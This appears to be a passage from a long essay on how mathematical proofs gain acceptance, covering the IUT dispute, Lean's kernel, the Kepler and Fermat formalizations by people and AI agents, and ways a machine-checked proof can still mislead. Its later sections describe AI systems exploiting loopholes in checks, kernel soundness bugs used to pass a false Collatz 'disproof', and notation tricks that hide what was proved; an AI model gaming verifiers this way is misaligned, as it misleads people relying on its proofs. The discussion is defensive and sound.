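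The other group, Project LANA, is independent of Mochizuki but in contact with him. ZEN University in Japan runs the project through its ZEN Mathematics Center, and preparations began in fall 2023. The project's members include Commelin and Adam Topaz, who have led a large Lean formalization before. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the interim report the project presented on 17 July 2026. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The papers do not make clear why two calculations of the same size are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of the procedure's several possible outputs comes to be identified with the data the input determines.

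These questions concern the same comparison that Scholze and Stix attacked. LANA nevertheless suspended judgment. It does not rule out a mathematical gap, but says that the difficulty may instead come from its members' limited understanding of the theory. It plans to make the open questions precise enough to write in Lean.

A complete formal proof would settle the matter more clearly than it would for the classification. The abc conjecture involves only primes, products and powers, so stating it in Lean takes a few lines that any number theorist could check. If Lean accepted a proof of those lines from its standard axioms, nobody would have to agree on what Mochizuki's definitions mean. They would still have to agree if only the first stage were formally proved, because Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 are both about objects that only IUT defines. A failed attempt would settle even less, since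 a rejected step may still be true.

### How much was missing, and who could supply it

Acceptance has not depended simply on how much an author leaves out. Perelman left out the most but did not have the most trouble getting his proof accepted. The detailed versions of it are four to eight times as long as his preprints, whereas the quasithin case added roughly a tenth to the length of the classification of finite simple groups. The disputed part of Mochizuki's argument is much smaller still, and he has written hundreds of further pages to explain it.

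Whether independent experts could fill the gap fits the outcomes better. Several teams could complete Perelman's proof without him. A group that includes experienced formalizers has had years to study the IUT proof and can consult its author, but many of its members still cannot supply the step.

The classification of finite simple groups fits this pattern less well, because during the 1980s nobody had filled the quasithin gap and very few people could have. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem because they believed someone had already filled it. Specialists who learned otherwise kept using the theorem because they expected that the gap could be filled. They were right, but experts had also expected Goldston and Yıldırım's lemma to be true, and it was false. So mathematicians may accept a theorem when they only believe that experts can fill the gap, and this belief is weaker evidence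 than a filled gap.

Another possible explanation for the different outcomes is that Perelman traveled to explain his proof, while Mochizuki has declined to lecture on his abroad. This probably affected how soon people read each proof, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Perelman soon stopped explaining and his proof was accepted anyway, whereas a week of discussion in Kyoto left Scholze and Stix more certain that Mochizuki's had failed. If they are right, the step is wrong and no expert can fill the gap.

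Mochizuki's proof has expert supporters, and referees recommended it for publication. But the supporters' explanations have not enabled specialists outside their circle to verify the step, so the proof still fails Easwaran's test of transferability. A proof can also fail to be accepted even when no gap is known. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, found no fatal gap but could not certify that the whole proof was correct.

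## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and what does it cost?

After referees could not fully certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Thomas Hales started a project to write the whole proof in a form that software could check. The project took more than a decade. A much smaller theorem shows what such a check involves.

### From tactic to kernel

Lean's official tutorial proves that if p is true and q is true, then "p and q and p" is true. The whole proof fits on one line, the second one here:

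```lean
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro hp; exact And.intro hq hp
```

Lean turns that line into this proof term:

```lean
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

It gets from one to the other, and then to a verdict, as follows:

1. The author writes the statement as a type. In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of data, so 3 has the type "natural number". In Lean a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the things that have that type. `hp : p` means that hp is a proof of p, and proving the theorem means constructing something of type `p ∧ q ∧ p`.
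2. The author gives tactics, which are commands for building a proof. `And.intro` is the rule that combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The command `apply And.intro hp` uses hp for the left half, which leaves `q ∧ p` to prove. The command after the semicolon proves that from hq and hp.
3. Lean assembles the result into a proof term, which contains the complete proof. This one is a function. It takes p, q and a proof of each, and returns hp paired with the pair of hq and hp. (The pointed brackets are short for `And.intro`.)
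4. The kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. The inner pair has type `q ∧ p`, so the whole has type `p ∧ q ∧ p`, which matches. If the term had been `⟨hq, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩`, its type would have been `q ∧ q ∧ p`, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Similarly, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q" therefore amounts to applying that function to the proof of P.

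The command `norm_num` from the √2 proof is also a tactic, and the arithmetic it finds becomes part of the term. Other tactics search the library for a theorem that fits.

The search can be as complicated as its programmer likes, because its result still has to pass the kernel. If a faulty tactic put hq in the wrong place in the term, the user would get an error message, not a false theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. The same is true of a proof written by an AI model, however the model found it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who built an early proof-checking system.

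The kernel does much less than the rest of Lean. It doesn't search for proofs, and before passing a definition to the kernel, Lean rewrites conveniences such as recursion in terms of a few basic operations. Kernels differ in size. The kernel of HOL Light, the proof assistant Hales mainly used, has a few hundred lines of code. In a 2025 discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's has about 20,000.

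Lean can export a proof term so that a separately written program can check it again. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one such checker, which can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original kernel. A second checker helps because a kernel can have bugs, but no checker can verify that the formal statement means what its author intended.

A kernel is of little use to mathematicians without a library, because a Lean proof can cite a published theorem only if somebody has formalized it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Lean's library, Mathlib, at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Taylor says Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics, but only selected research topics. Much of the work of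 formalizing research papers has therefore been building the background that they assume.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. In outline, it runs:

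1. Divide space into cells that fit the arrangement of balls. This reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbors.
2. Record the neighbors as a planar graph, a set of points joined by lines that do not cross. In any counterexample, this graph must meet a long list of conditions. Hales called graphs that meet them tame, and a computer program listed them all.
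3. For each tame graph, try to place real balls in that pattern. A second program replaced the exact geometric conditions with weaker linear ones and showed that even these could not all hold.
4. Support the other steps with nearly a thousand inequalities, which a third program verified.

Twelve referees worked on the proof for years. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, says that they "became exhausted and quit". Jeffrey Lagarias, who described the review, reported that the referees had checked many specific assertions and found them all essentially correct. He said they were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but that it was hard for people to check every step of such a proof reliably. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. The journal's editors announced that referees of computer-assisted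 proofs might not check the computer part line by line.

Hales had announced the formalization project, Flyspeck, in January 2003, out of frustration with the delay. As he rewrote the text to make every condition explicit, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the growth came from the complicated way he had divided space. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a different division that was easier to describe but needed longer computer calculations. Hales adopted it, and the final text has about 300 pages. He recalls asking himself every week whether to revise the mathematics or formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end, revising was always the better choice.

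The inequalities were the hardest part to formalize, because each one has to hold at infinitely many points. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), illustrates the difficulty with a small example, proving that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 (1 − 1.11) and 1.22 (2 − 0.78). This does not prove the claim, because the lower bound is negative. But if we split the range at 1.5 and bound each half separately, the lower bounds become 0.01 and 0.39, which proves it. The inequalities in the Kepler proof have up to six variables, so simple splitting would have produced far too many pieces. The team used sharper estimates based on rates of change, and still had to divide the problem into more than 23,000 inequalities.

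HOL Light proved each inequality without using the computer's built-in arithmetic for decimals, so it had to prove the result of every addition and multiplication as a small theorem. The inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours in 2014, while the main part of the proof takes about five hours on a laptop. The proof scripts come to about half a million lines, and Hales estimates the labor at 20 work-years.

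The formal theorem avoids the word "density". It says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds the centers of at most

> πr³/√18 + cr²

balls. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the density, apart from effects at the boundary. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and the last term shrinks to zero as the container grows.

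Hales and his colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant was in the original proof of the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the tame graphs. It had not affected the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. The referees were therefore right to judge that the approach worked without certifying every step.

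Hales and colleagues formalized the rewritten proof, so they do not claim to have verified the original. The result is also not quite a single formal proof. Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer had verified the list of tame graphs in Isabelle, and the HOL Light proof assumes their theorem, which the team translated by hand. Hales calls this translation the project's weakest link.

### What the landmark projects cost

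Only a few theorems of this difficulty had formal proofs before 2026. The line counts in this table include only the code that people or AI systems wrote, not the proof terms generated from it.

| Theorem | Year | Proof assistant | Size | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four color theorem | 2005 | Coq | about 60,000 lines | Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner, several years |
| Odd-order theorem | 2012 | Coq | about 150,000 lines | Gonthier's team, more than six years |
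| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | HOL Light, Isabelle | about 500,000 lines | about 20 work-years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | Lean | – | volunteers, about a year and a half |
| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | 2026 | Lean | – | a human team, then the AI system Gauss |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | 2026 | Lean | about 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 | Gauss |
| Fermat's last theorem | 2026 | Lean | 13 million lines | dozens of AI agents, 11 days |

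The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. Scholze asked for the check because the argument involved more objects than he could keep in mind at once, and he expected readers to have the same trouble. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, now members of Project LANA, led the work.

Line counts are rough measures of size. For 24 dimensions, the table uses the figures in Hales's 2026 essay, which are higher than the 120,000 lines that Scientific American reported. The two counts may cover different versions of the code.

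### What autoformalization changed

In 2008 Hales gave the usual benchmark for formalizing a textbook as one week of work per printed page. His own project was slower, at twenty work-years for 300 pages, or more than three weeks per page, although that figure includes verifying the computer programs. At such rates, hardly anyone would formalize an ordinary research paper.

Autoformalization, in which an AI system reads the paper and writes the formal proof, became practical within about a year. Hales dates an early success to September 2025, when Math, Inc. formalized the prime number theorem. People gave its system further guidance whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology written in two weeks, covering much of a standard textbook. In May a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

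The Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem that Anthropic announced in September is the largest of these projects. It follows a simplified account, by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, of Wiles's original 129-page paper. It also uses Mathlib and adapts 106 files from earlier Lean projects on the theorem. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, and the agents wrote the rest.

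The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could pick any unproved statement and work on only that one. Hales's collaborators in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi had divided their work in the same way, since any formal proof of a lemma advances the project, whoever writes it.

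Before agents tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written. According to Anthropic's timeline, these checks caught several false statements early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed a limit on the denominators in certain series. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned proof, noting that the statement might still be true.

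The agents worked faster than they expected. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish an important theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening.

The run used about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or more than 400 for every line of the finished proof. A line of code contains far fewer, so most of the output presumably went into reasoning, coordination and failed attempts. Formalizing a theorem of this size therefore still takes a lot of computing, but individuals can manage smaller projects. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

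Taylor describes the same change as an ordinary user. He took a Lean course in fall 2025 and says he was probably its worst student. In February 2026, formalizing a paper with AI was still difficult and the code was very poor, but within a month he and a collaborator had two of their joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues in his field have since done the same. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of class time were enough for him to check confidently that his papers had been formalized correctly. The AI writes the proofs, so he only has to read the definitions and statements.

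These reports come mostly from companies and enthusiasts, who have less reason to describe failed projects. But anyone can run the finished Lean files, so the claim that a particular proof passes is much easier to test than most claims about AI. Anthropic had two external checkers confirm the Fermat proof. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, since nobody doubted the theorem. He thinks it matters because of what formalization can now do.

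### Length and readability

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal source. *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, a Breaking Math newsletter article, puts it at 20 to 100 for Lean. Wiedijk measured it on a few texts in 2000 and got about four. He compressed both versions first, which removes much of the repetition in formal code, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

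Assuming 40 lines to a printed page, the Kepler proof has roughly 40 lines of code for each printed line, based on about 1,700 lines of code for each of its 300 pages. For Fermat's last theorem, the ratio is roughly 2,500 to 1, based on 13 million lines of code for 129 pages.

That does not mean Wiles omitted 60 times as much per page as Hales. Wiles cites deep theorems by Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell that are proved in other papers, and the Lean version had to include proofs of the cases it needed. A fair comparison would add the pages of those papers, and of the background they rely on, to the 129. The Kepler text had also been rewritten for formalization, and its conditions were already explicit.

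Some of the length comes from the way AI systems write. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are automatically generated boilerplate, and about 7 percent of the rest is left over from the failed attempts. In the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof, pruning removed about 60 percent of the code without changing the theorem. If the Fermat proof shrank by the same proportion, it would still have about 5 million lines, twice the size of Mathlib.

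Human formalizers had to keep their code understandable to work on it together. Hales's team gave each lemma a random seven-letter identifier, such as OUIJTWY, that appears in both the book and the formal proof, so a reader who doubts a lemma in the book can look up its formal version. Prove2Me keeps a plain-language description next to each formal statement, and Anthropic has published a guide to the Fermat proof. But that proof also contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and Anthropic says most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

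A proof does not have to meet Mathlib's standards to be useful. Buzzard told Anthropic that machine-written formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on. Taylor uses autoformalization to check quickly whether a theorem is correct. He still thinks formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard may give the deepest understanding of it, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

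## What can still be wrong with a machine-checked proof?

Taylor reads only the statements and definitions in his formalized papers, because Lean has checked everything else. Someone who receives Lean code from a stranger, or from an AI system, has more to check. In his Xena post of 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions that a reader should settle before believing that Lean has verified a theorem:

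1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard rejects two simple views of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. One is that every paper with Lean code must be correct. The other is that the code is only weak evidence of correctness, because Lean's kernel recently had a serious bug and AI systems tend to exploit loopholes in the tests they have to pass.

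### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives a failed attempt to state Fermat's last theorem in Lean. With different letters and a shorter name, it reads:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

In words, the definition states that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It should have required x, y and z to be positive. Lean still compiles the definition, because a false statement can be well formed, but would reject any attempt to prove it.

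If a misstatement makes a theorem false, nobody can prove it. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. DeDeo and Duede mention an early Isabelle formalization of quadratic reciprocity, which is a theorem about pairs of odd primes. The formal proof followed the informal one, but no number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the theorem held only because there were no pairs of primes for it to apply to.

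A small oversight can produce a definition that nothing satisfies. Suppose we define a prime as a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. This works if divisors must be natural numbers. But if they can be any integers, −1 divides every number, so no number is prime.

Formalizers guard against such mistakes by testing definitions, much as programmers test software. Trying to prove that 7 is prime would have exposed the empty definition at once. DeDeo and Duede quote a leader of the sphere-packing project, who thinks careful design and clever testing usually catch the bugs, but some appear only when someone tries something "very bizarre or very deep". Passing more tests makes a definition more credible but doesn't prove that it is the right one.

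The amount of code a reader has to examine varies widely. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake in Buzzard's two lines by reading them. Checking a statement of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, can take far more reading. As of November, a Lean statement of it submitted to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts involved, such as the cycle class map. At 40 lines to a page, a reader would have to work through about 250 pages, which do not include a proof of the conjecture, to be sure that the statement is right.

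A formal statement can also be correct but differ from the result a paper announces. Buzzard says that around 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40 percent if each paper had one, so these figures are approximate. For around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete.

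One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, but it is not the conjecture. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had verified the conjecture.

Three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. (This may be why Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives the total as 719.) Lean would normally reject a calculation with a wrong sign, so formalizing these papers would probably have exposed the error. But three retractions in about a month are weak evidence of how many of the other 400 or so papers without Lean code are wrong.

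Statements that don't match what was proved may be a more common problem than faulty checking. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own AI-written pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. This is one small site, and AI agents also made the comparison, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere.

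### Does the code compile?

The kernel checks proofs while Lean compiles a file, so code that does not compile has not passed the check. In a December 2025 *Zulip Chat Archive* discussion of claimed solutions to open problems, Jason Rute said that proofs by cranks and AI systems often fail to compile.

Confirming that a very large proof compiles can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the work compiled there. Few mathematicians could repeat this check without similar help.

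A proof that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. Two of the 26 files at Artificial Wasteland no longer compiled under the newest release. The site repaired both without changing any theorem, so the failures did not mean the mathematics was wrong. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had specified which version of Lean to use, so readers who followed the others could get different results from month to month.

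Before he first tried to compile Anthropic's code on his computer, Buzzard put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. He did this because a Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation, and in theory these could delete a user's files. They could also interfere with the check itself.

### Does the code prove that statement?

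The simplest way to make Lean accept an unproved theorem is to assume it. An author can declare any statement to be an axiom, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from it. The placeholder `sorry` works the same way. Naskrecki explains in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* that Lean turns `sorry` into a special term, so it shows up when a user asks which axioms a theorem depends on.

Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms:

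- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a user groups related objects together, the groups that contain two related objects are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to select an object from any collection that is not empty.

An author may add an axiom honestly, for example because the proof needs a published theorem that nobody has formalized. Rute would not rule out such axioms completely. The formal proof then has an openly stated gap, and the theorem is only as reliable as the assumption. The AI system that formalized Pham's paper left a gap like this when it assumed a bound whose printed proof had failed.

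The axioms a theorem depends on can change even when its written proof does not. Under the newest version of Lean, eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems depended on `Classical.choice`, although their pages stated or implied that they did not. A library change had led Lean to find a different proof of a minor fact, which added the axiom without changing what the theorems meant.

Another possibility is that the theorem on the screen does not mean what it appears to mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives this example:

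```lean
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

One Lean file contains a theorem that Lean's display commands print as "1 + 0 = 0". An earlier line in the file tells Lean to treat the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication, so Lean has proved that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. The file compiles, an additional checking tool accepts it, and the list of axioms looks normal. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but anyone who reads only the displayed theorem will misunderstand it. In a file of several thousand lines, the earlier line would be easy to miss.

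Programs inside the file create a further risk, which Lean users had discussed well before AI systems wrote much of the code. A 2023 message in the *Zulip Chat Archive* warned that Lean's approval means little if the proof comes from someone you do not trust. The most realistic abuse its author could think of was academic fraud, in which an ambitious scientist hid a trick inside a convincing tactic. The message did not describe this as a big problem, because people did not usually use Lean in adversarial settings. That assumption is less safe when the proofs come from an AI system trained to produce proofs that pass.

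A tool called comparator deals with most of these problems by separating the statement from the proof. According to the instructions on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the reader writes a short challenge file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. A separate solution file contains the code the reader does not trust. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement and uses only axioms the reader has permitted. Rute's example would fail, because the plus sign in the challenge file would still mean addition.

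Comparator also exports the finished proof and checks it separately from the author's programs. The exported proof is only data, so it cannot run hostile code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports using such an export for a proof of 17 million lines. But a bug in the kernel that checks the export could still let an invalid proof pass.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

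The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. The procedure halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this step with the result. Starting from 6, for example, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which should have no proof in Lean and from which every other statement follows. This showed that the fault was in Lean, because `False` cannot be true, whereas the Collatz conjecture might really be false.

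de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. The bug concerned inductive types, which an author defines by giving rules for building their members. A list of numbers, for instance, is either empty or a number followed by another list. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type inside another inductive type. For example, someone might define a tree as a label together with a list of smaller trees. In outline, the kernel went wrong as follows:

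1. To check a nested definition, the kernel replaced the inner type, here "list of trees", with a temporary type that had the same building rules.
2. The rules for building a list of trees mention trees, so "tree" also appeared in the temporary type, where the kernel checked it.
3. Some types have a phantom parameter, meaning one that none of their building rules mention. This parameter disappeared from the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it.
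4. An author could put a malformed expression in that position and use it to derive `False`.

Lean's logic does not allow such an expression, so de Moura calls this an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the theory. The developers published a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

An author was unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The part of Lean that translates an author's text does check the expression, so exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested that Lean should restrict such programs. De Moura replied that an attacker could bypass the restriction by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

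The Collatz bug was the second kernel bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes that Lean (2026) published on 22 July. A hostile program could exploit that bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator already protected against it. Comparator did not protect against the Collatz bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), because the malformed expression was part of the exported proof.

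### Checking with more than one kernel

The Collatz proof also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel that many users relied on as a second check. Nanoda did not have the same bug and checked the expression that the official kernel ignored. But the version Kumar used was a week old and had a different bug. When an expression extracted one component of a larger object, this version did not verify the name given for the object's type, so it wrongly accepted the malformed expression.

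Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had already fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

Checking a proof with two kernels protects very well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof would have to trigger a bug in each kernel by chance to pass. It protects less well against deliberate attacks, because if each kernel has a bug, an attacker may be able to write a single proof that exploits both.

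Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had detected a false proof that the original kernel had accepted, and storing complete proof terms for another program to check takes a lot of memory. He thinks Lean's design puts too much into the kernel. Isabelle follows an older design that protects a small set of inference rules inside the program and does not need to store proof terms. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

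Two days later de Moura reported evidence for second checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel, and it found several more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them, which shows that it can reject proofs that the official kernel accepts. This does not quite answer Paulson, because Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had relied on a false theorem.

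Different kernels can also share a mistake. Lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a translation of the official kernel's. In another bug, which the developers fixed later, a test returned "no" when it should have reported a malformed expression. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, although lean4lean probably would not have.

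One response is to prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro had found and fixed an earlier soundness bug while trying to do this for lean4lean. His proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

By October the developers had a complete proof for another kernel, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote and verified it under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

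This proof of consistency may look circular because the official Lean kernel checked it, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But the known bugs could hardly affect a proof by accident, and anyone can now recheck the proof with other kernels. The proof also depends on whether its formal definition of consistency is right, so Buzzard's question about statements applies to it too.

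A verified kernel still runs on unverified software. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying the marks of a successful check next to a nonsensical proof. The error was in a basic function for extracting part of a text, not in the kernel's logic, and a later version of Lean corrected it.

To guard against errors in Lean's compiler and supporting code, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. A fault in the software that runs one is unlikely to occur in the software that runs the other.

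Users can now run the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron with a single command. An attacker would have to get the same invalid proof past all of them, which is far harder than getting it past the official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. But de Moura warns that the current way of using external kernels will not work for the largest projects. One collection of Lean code already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

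### Where the unstated assumptions go

A formal proof removes the kind of unstated step that made Kempe's argument fail. Lean would have required a proof that his first color swap could not interfere with the second, and no such proof exists. The same is true of the step for d = 4. Readers no longer have to judge whether the author checked a step or whether the referee skipped it because it looked familiar.

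Readers still have to assume that the underlying logic is consistent, but they assume much the same about an informal proof. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Werner translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. Someone who trusts set theory with those axioms therefore has little reason to fear a contradiction in Lean's logic.

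A machine-checked proof can also rest on unstated assumptions in the supporting software and in the definitions. In *who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan (writing as kirancodes) describes a test in which Claude ran a file-compression library with a Lean proof of correctness more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. According to a summary quoted on Hacker News, the test found two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. One was a memory error in the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The other let an attacker make the library unavailable, because the specification had no requirement ruling this out.

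Software errors are easier to deal with than errors in definitions. All Lean theorems depend on much the same software, so many people have a reason to look for bugs in it, and they can recheck old proofs after each repair. Definitions outside Mathlib may matter to only one project, and perhaps nobody has read them carefully, as with the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti. Readers have little to take on trust if a theorem can be stated with Mathlib's definitions alone and several kernels accept its proof, but if stating it takes thousands of new lines, they have to trust those lines until somebody has checked them.

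## Can a proof be accepted if no one has read it?

A person can confirm that several kernels accept a Lean proof without knowing why the theorem is true. The dispute over whether such a check justifies believing the theorem has gone on since 1979, when the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*.

### The case against unread proofs

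De Millo, Lipton and Perlis held that a theorem becomes credible when its proof survives scrutiny and use by other people. The author explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. Readers who find it interesting restate it in their own terms, simplify it, generalize it and use it in other fields. On this account, a theorem that nobody uses stays doubtful however careful its author was.

In one of their examples, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third group then reached the American result by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

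The article argued against program verification, the attempt to prove that a computer program meets a precise specification. De Millo and his co-authors thought that verifying even a small program would take dozens of tedious pages. They expected that nobody would sketch such a proof for a friend or look for a neater version, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all. Their argument combines a prediction that nobody will study a proof of that kind with a claim that a proof nobody has studied gives little reason for belief.

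In the same year the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related problem about the four color theorem. The 1976 proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions, far too many to check by hand. Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through and verify it. No mathematician had surveyed this one, so accepting it meant changing what counts as a proof.

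Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and their greatest genius, Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can check, and later announces some whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians start to justify these by writing "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that citing a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting a computer. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. If Teller is right, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof.

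James Fetzer, another philosopher, shared the doubts about program verification but rejected the social argument for them. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he pointed out that a community can approve an invalid proof, as mathematicians did with Kempe's. His own objection was that a proof can show only what a program will output if a machine carries out every instruction correctly. Whether a particular machine does so is a causal question, and only observation can provide evidence for the answer. For example, a proof that a program adds correctly does not rule out a faulty chip. Several computer scientists replied that nobody had expected a proof to guarantee hardware.

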